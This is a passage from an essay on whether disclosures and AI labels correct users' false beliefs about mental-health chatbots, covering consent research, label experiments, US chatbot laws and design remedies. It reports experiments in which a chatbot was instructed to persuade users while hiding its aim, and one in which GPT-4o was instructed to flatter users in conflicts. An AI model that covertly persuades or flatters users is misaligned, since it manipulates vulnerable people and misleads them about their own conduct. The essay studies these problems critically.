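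Putting so much weight on the company's conduct creates a loophole. Millum and Bromwich hold that nobody can illegitimately withhold what she doesn't know. If a researcher doesn't know about a risk that her colleagues have already published, her participants' consent is still valid, although she has failed in her professional duty to keep up with her field. A chatbot company that never tests its app has no figure to hide from Stuart and no professional duties to breach. It would seem to be in a safer position than a competitor that ran a good trial and got a disappointing result.

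Their own conditions can close most of this gap. A company that has never tested its app still knows that it has no evidence the app works. People choosing between the app and a therapy group would want to know that, and if the company advertises the app as helpful, they would reasonably expect it to say so.

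## Which of the three can disclosure correct?

A company can tell its users everything they would want to know and still leave some of them with false beliefs. Moira, Stuart and Tess all read the same accurate notice, but only Tess understood it and applied it to herself.

Disclosure supplies facts, so it should help most when someone lacks them. A misconception should therefore be the easiest error to correct, because many users have never heard that a chatbot company has none of a therapist's duties. Disclosure should partly correct a misestimation, since a person can learn the right figure but may doubt or forget it. Hope needs no correction, but unrealistic optimism should be the hardest error to correct, because someone who knows that an app helps 10 in 100 people, and is sure she will be one of them, already has the fact.

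Moira doesn't fit this prediction, because she has a misconception even though she can repeat the notice almost word for word. A trial with medical patients suggests what might help her.

### A 12-minute explanation

When Christopher and colleagues began their trial in 2015, they knew of no study that had tried to reduce therapeutic misconception. They recruited 154 patients with heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression, none of whom was in a clinical trial. Each patient considered joining an imaginary trial for their own illness. The diabetes patients, for example, heard about a study comparing a new inhaled insulin with an approved one.

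Every patient watched a narrated slideshow that imitated an ordinary consent procedure. A randomly chosen 74 of them first watched a 12-minute slideshow about why trials work as they do. It explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better, and that they assign treatments by chance so that nobody's preferences can distort the comparison. It gave similar reasons for limiting doses and for keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is taking what. It also explained that all these methods exist to make the results valid and do nothing to improve anyone's care.

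On the Therapeutic Misconception Scale, which runs from 10 to 50, patients who had seen the extra slideshow averaged 24.9 and the others 30.9. The paper's abstract gives the slideshow group's average as 26.4, and Psychiatric News repeated that number. The discrepancy matters because the researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 5 points would be meaningful, and 26.4 would reduce the difference from 6 points to 4.5. The main text and table both give 24.9, and the text also gives the 6-point difference, so 24.9 is probably right.

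Christopher and colleagues equate 6 points with changing two or three of the ten answers from wrong to right. The average score per statement fell from 3.1 to 2.5 on a scale where 3 is neutral. The typical patient therefore went from having no firm view to mildly disagreeing with the misconception, and some patients must still have held it.

The comparison group had received the information that patients usually get about a trial. The extra slideshow mainly added the reasons for the trial's rules. A patient who is told that chance decides which drug she gets can still believe that the doctors will make an exception for her, as the 25-year-old woman in the 1982 interviews did. She has less reason to believe this once she understands that exceptions would ruin the result. But the trial can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of repetition, because the slideshow group spent 12 minutes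 longer on the subject and probably heard several facts twice.

The patients also had nothing at stake, because the trial didn't exist. People accept random assignment more easily when it won't decide their own treatment. The patients also answered the questionnaire straight after seeing the slides.

Some researchers had feared that correcting the misconception would drive patients away from trials. In the group with the extra slideshow, 38 of 74 patients said they would take part, compared with 45 of 80 in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is weak reassurance because the groups were small enough that a true drop of 20 percentage points would also fit the results. Misconception scores provide stronger evidence, as they were almost the same in patients who were willing to join (27.9) and those who were not (27.8).

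A chatbot company could write a similar explanation. It could tell users that the replies seem personal because the program composes each one from what they type and perhaps from earlier conversations. It could add that it sells a general product and employs no one to check whether individual users are getting better. Moira dismissed the notice as something the lawyers had put in, but she might find it harder to dismiss an account of how the app produces the replies that convinced her. This is a guess, since Christopher and colleagues tested patients, not chatbot users.

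### Telling people the odds

Some of the best evidence that figures can correct a misestimation comes from research on drug advertising. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch showed US adults real advertisements for prescription drugs. One group saw the usual small print, and the other saw a one-page table of how many people had good and bad outcomes with and without each drug. For a cholesterol-lowering drug, 72% of those with the table stated the benefit correctly, compared with 9% of those with the small print. Most people in the small-print group overestimated the benefit, many of them at least tenfold, so Stuart's sixfold error seems ordinary by comparison.

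The figures also changed what people said they would choose. In an imaginary choice between two heartburn drugs, 68% of people with the table picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of those without it. Stuart faced a similar choice when his doctor offered him the therapy group. A table showing his app's 10 in 100 beside the group's 30 in 100 might have helped him more than a notice about the app alone.

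Psychologists often recommend giving odds as frequencies, such as "10 in 100", instead of percentages. Frequencies help when people have to combine several probabilities, for example to work out what a positive screening test means, but the advice is less well supported for a single rate. Woloshin and Schwartz found in a large randomised trial in 2011 that people understood percentages slightly better. Writing "10 in 100" instead of "10%" would probably not have helped Stuart, and neither format would help him if the company left out how many users would have improved anyway.

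### When someone thinks the odds don't apply to her

Participants in the drug advertising trials judged how well a drug works in general. An unrealistic optimist may judge that correctly and still overestimate her own chance of benefiting. In the cancer trials, unrealistic optimism had no clear connection with whether patients understood the trial's purpose, so explaining the purpose better would probably not have reduced the optimism.

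Attempts to correct optimism directly have a poor record. In the four studies in *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (1995), Weinstein and Klein had people compare their own health risks with other people's. They tried remedies that included information about risk factors, but none consistently reduced the optimism.

Other studies have tested how people respond to learning the average risk. For *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality* (2011), Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked participants to estimate their own chances of suffering various misfortunes, such as a burglary. The researchers then told them how often each one happens to people like them, and later asked again. Participants changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher, so they seemed to partly ignore bad news.

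Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) disputed this in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating*, arguing that the method can make rational people look biased. Suppose a non-smoker puts the average risk of a lung disease at 20% and her own at 5%. A researcher then tells her the average is 10%. This is higher than her estimate for herself, so the original method classes it as bad news. But it is lower than her estimate of the average, so she has no reason to raise her own figure. If she leaves it at 5%, the researcher will wrongly record that she ignored bad news. Shah and colleagues ran five experiments and found no optimistic updating once they allowed for such problems. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with further tests in which the asymmetry remained.

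The dispute is about whether good news moves people more than bad news. In these experiments people revised their estimates of their own chances after hearing an average, so base rates are of some use even against optimism. But the averages were new to them. A user who already knows that her app helps 10 in 100 people, and gives herself a 60% chance, will learn nothing if the company repeats the figure.

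A figure that addresses her reason for expecting to do better may be more useful. If she says, "I always finish what I start", the company could tell her how people who completed every exercise got on, compared with equally diligent people who didn't have the app. Suppose 15 in 100 of them felt better because of it. She would then have good grounds for raising her estimate from 10% to 15%, but not to 60%. But few trials are large enough to give reliable figures for such small groups, and a company could abuse the method by searching for the group that did best.

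### What an AI label changes

Most notices on chatbots tell the user that she is talking to an AI but give neither reasons nor odds. Recent experiments have found that this disclosure alone changes very little.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and to hide that it was doing so. One group saw no label. Another saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

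Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label, and only 6.3 points among those who had seen the instructions. This last group also found the chatbot more manipulative and about 5 points colder, and argued back more.

Nearly 98% of the people who saw the AI label remembered it afterwards, but the label failed, probably because they learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. People did learn something new from the instructions, and that changed how much the chatbot influenced them.

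This result supports the prediction that disclosure works best on a mistake about purpose. But the conversations were about politics and lasted a few minutes, and half of the persuasive effect remained even though people had read the chatbot's instructions. A wellness company would also find it harder to disclose its purpose so plainly. If a chatbot ends every reply with a question because its developers trained it on answers that people rated highly, there may be no written instruction to quote.

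In another experiment the warnings were more relevant to emotional support but less effective. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. People saw one of three banners above the chat, or none. The simplest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

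The simplest banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two fuller warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and how inclined they felt to use it again. The largest effect was -0.18 standard deviations, which means that a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The warnings did not reduce people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared for them, and they did not reliably make people less sure that they had been right or more willing to apologise.

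Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot without changing its influence. The second claim is a little too strong. They had planned to treat an effect as negligible only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were in the right, they could not rule out improvements of up to about 0.2 from either of the fuller warnings. A warning could therefore have a small benefit that this experiment missed.

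Both experiments told people how the chatbot would behave, but only the political one changed its influence. This may be because the political participants read exactly what the chatbot would argue and how, while the people in conflict read only that a chatbot "may" flatter them, so each could suppose that in this case it was right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, noting that people readily think a bias affects others but not themselves. A user who responds like this has understood the warning without appreciating it, as Moira did with the notice. Praise of one's own conduct is also probably harder to discount than an argument about a policy.

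Labels may have more effect on how much empathy people feel in a reply, but the evidence conflicts. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people wrote about an emotional experience and received a reply. They felt less empathy in the reply if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Festor and colleagues then asked 641 people to rate relationship advice, some written by people and some by GPT-4. The label made little difference to the ratings, and its overall effect did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for overall quality when readers thought a person had written it and 3.91 when they thought an AI had.

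The difference may arise because people in the earlier experiments read replies to their own troubles, while those in the newer one judged advice meant for somebody else. Wellness users also read replies to their own troubles, but they usually know they are talking to a program before they see any label.

A disclaimer within the conversation may have more effect than a banner above it. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people in the US rated companion chatbots that drew attention to being AI as less likeable, and rated them lower on cognitive trust. But *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study with only 52 participants, found that some people took an AI disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest and self-aware, and trusted it more.

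Lower trust may not lead to more careful behaviour either. In the UK trial of advice from GPT-4o, most participants followed the advice despite a warning to treat it with caution.

### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University think that reminding people a chatbot is not human may be useless or even harmful. Their opinion paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. The Independent's article *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI* gives its title as "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky". The paper draws on earlier research and did not test any reminders.

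UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that reminders will probably fail, mainly because people who form attachments to chatbots already know what they are attached to. It also describes two ways reminders might backfire. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. A reminder might therefore encourage them to reveal more, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Reminders could also sadden someone who feels that the chatbot is all they have. In extreme cases, a person might want to die to join the chatbot in its world.

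If users already know that the chatbot is not human, it isn't obvious why a reminder should make them more confiding or more unhappy. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that knowing a fact is different from having to face it at a bad moment. A widower knows that his wife is dead, but a form that asks for his marital status can still upset him. This reply seems right to me, and it explains why they care so much about when reminders appear and how companies word them.

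The evidence for serious harm is thin. Campos-Castillo refers to a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot. The message shows that someone can have such a wish, but not that a reminder caused or strengthened it. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), she also mentions two teenagers who wrote "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to other realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to their chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both.

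Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that such reminders don't commonly distress people. Their "not human" banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation, and people who saw it felt as understood by the chatbot as those who didn't. If the banner had commonly caused distress, that feeling might have been weaker. But the participants were paid volunteers having a single conversation about an awkward dispute, and the researchers did not measure distress or loneliness. Little can be inferred from the result about an isolated person who talks to the same companion every night.

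In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius says that chatbot companies hold the data that could settle the question. She would like them to share it with researchers and publish the results, whatever they show. She objects to interrupting people with a fact they already know, not to honesty about what a chatbot is. She would ban chatbots from lying about their status and companies from marketing them ambiguously.

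### What the law requires chatbots to say

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the kind of notice that had no effect in these experiments. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted eleven US states that had passed consumer chatbot laws by June 2026, most of them since the start of 2025.

New York was one of the first to require disclosure. Since 5 November 2025, companies that run AI companions have had to tell users at the start of a session, and every three hours during continued use, that they are not talking to a human, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. Campos-Castillo told Higley that companies must also tell users that the AI cannot feel human emotion, but the governor's announcement doesn't mention this. The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, according to The Indian Express'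 *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, so it might not cover some wellness chatbots, such as a sleep app without a personality.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Under the law, a companion chatbot must identify itself as AI if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. Users the company knows are minors must also get a reminder every three hours. Utah's 2025 law specifically covers mental health chatbots. Such a chatbot must tell users it is AI before the first use, after a break of more than a week, and whenever a user asks. The company must also label any advertising in the conversation and may not use what users type to target ads.

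Washington's notice will be much like New York's. From 1 January 2027, companion chatbots in Washington must disclose that they are "artificially generated and not human", also at the start and every three hours (Buckley, *Washington State Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law*, 2026). Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a similar Oregon law that starts on the same day and lets users sue for $1,000 per violation. Some states require hourly reminders for minors (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

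Two other laws restrict what a chatbot may claim. Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. New York signed a further law on 28 October 2026 that protects only people under 18. The behaviour it forbids includes flattery, claims of a professional relationship, and using what a minor said about their health in an earlier session (Legal 500, *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors*, 2026).

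| Law | Requirement | Status on 5 December 2026 | Error it could correct or prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Say that the user is not talking to a human | In force | Thinking a person is replying |
| California, SB 243 | Identify as AI where a user might be misled; remind minors | In force | Thinking a person is replying |
| Utah, 2025 law | Identify as AI; label advertising | In force | Thinking a person is replying; mistaking an advertisement for advice |
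| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Inform users that they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 | Thinking a person is replying |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | Do not pose as a licensed professional | In force | Misconception about who is responsible |
| Washington, HB 2225, and Oregon, SB 1546 | Identify as AI | From 1 January 2027 | Thinking a person is replying |
| New York, Article 48 | Do not claim a professional relationship with a minor or flatter one | From 1 January 2027 | Misconception, in minors |

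Telling users "I am an AI" doesn't tell them the chatbot's purpose or the odds that it will help or harm them. Moira knows that her app is an AI but thinks it is treating her. Nadia also knows that her app is an AI but believes the company must keep her secrets. Stuart could see the notice every three hours for two months and still think that the app helps 60 people in 100. These notices don't have to state how often a chatbot helps or harms its users.

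The notice is still useful for people who don't know. These might include the recipients of Koko's messages, if the label was missing, and someone talking to a chatbot character that claims to be a licensed human therapist. For them the fact is new and concerns what they are agreeing to. Lawmakers may be mistaken, however, to expect the same notice to protect people who already know.

Utah's rule on advertising comes closer to correcting the misconception that matters most on commercial chatbots. A user who sees the word "advertisement" beside a suggestion learns that someone else is meant to profit from it. The rule doesn't cover less obvious commercial aims, such as keeping her subscribed.

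### Explaining the app before people need it

Therapists usually begin by explaining what they can and can't do, a practice known as role induction. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) write in *The Agony of Opacity* that it covers how the therapist's role differs from a friend's, when the therapist might have to break confidentiality, how sessions will work, and what the client can do if she is unhappy with them. They point out that chatbot users mostly get no such introduction. Users and clinicians have asked for one. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 for *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of how chatbots refuse requests, and both groups wanted early, substantive information about what a chatbot can provide.

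An app like Moira's could give this explanation when she signs up. People rarely sign up to a general assistant for emotional support, so it could offer the explanation when a conversation first turns personal, but by then the user may be upset. Pendse and colleagues cite research showing that distressed people find new information harder to process and are quicker to follow instructions from an apparent authority. They also warn that each extra step before support drives some people away.

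One of their proposals would avoid part of this problem. Psychiatric patients sometimes write an advance directive while they are well, recording what they want to happen in a crisis. A chatbot could similarly ask its users, on a calm day, whom they would phone if they felt much worse. Moira would have to name someone other than the app, so even if she still believed it was treating her, she would no longer be relying on it alone. Pendse and colleagues offer this as a design idea and have not tested it.

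### Asking users to say it back

A company could also ask users to explain the notice in their own words and correct what they get wrong. In 2004, Flory and Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve participants' understanding of research. Videos and better consent forms often made no difference, while longer conversations with staff seemed to work best. Testing people and correcting their answers raised scores in all five trials that tried it, although some participants may simply have memorised the answers.

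The app would have to ask Moira about her own case: "If you felt worse next week, who would notice?" If she answered "You would", it could explain that nobody would, and ask again a few days later. Such a thoughtful question might itself make her feel that the app was looking after her, so a company should check whether asking it corrects more misconceptions than it creates.

### Publishing outcome figures

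The app could show Stuart a short table like the ones in the drug advertising trials, giving the number of people who feel better and the number who feel worse after two months with the app and without it. The table would be most useful if it also gave figures for a workbook and a therapy group, since his most serious mistake was to turn the group down.

This is harder for chatbots than for drugs. A pill keeps the ingredients it had in the trial, but a company may have replaced the model behind its chatbot several times since. The table would need to include the version the researchers tested, and the company would have to decide when a new version had changed enough to need a new trial. Until the company had new results, it could say only that the old figures might no longer apply.

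### Changing the product or its marketing

Some misconceptions come from how companies describe their chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that descriptions such as "compassionate" and "empathetic" may give people a false idea of what a chatbot can do. Removing such words from an advertisement is surely easier than persuading its readers to disregard them.

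Companies can also change how the chatbot behaves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it could offer several perspectives on a conflict, or ask questions that help people think, instead of agreeing at once. This would work even on users who ignore every warning. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a Penn State University finding that tools for checking a chatbot's statements can make users more sceptical. Such tools suit factual claims better than a claim like "you did nothing wrong", which users cannot look up.

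New York's law for minors goes furthest in this direction, since it would remove much of what makes a chatbot seem like a carer. One drawback is that a 16-year-old who tells a chatbot about her panic attacks on Monday will have to explain them again on Tuesday, because the chatbot isn't allowed to use what she said about her health. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* quotes a policy analyst, Justine Gluck, who warns that several of the forbidden categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear when ordinary responsiveness becomes a violation. The law also does nothing for adults such as Moira, who is 44.

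A company could instead make more of Moira's belief true by having someone watch for signs that she was getting worse. It could measure her mood every week, tell her plainly about any decline, and pay a clinician to review the worrying cases, much as the team behind Kai did. That would cost far more than a notice, and regulators might then treat the app as a medical device.
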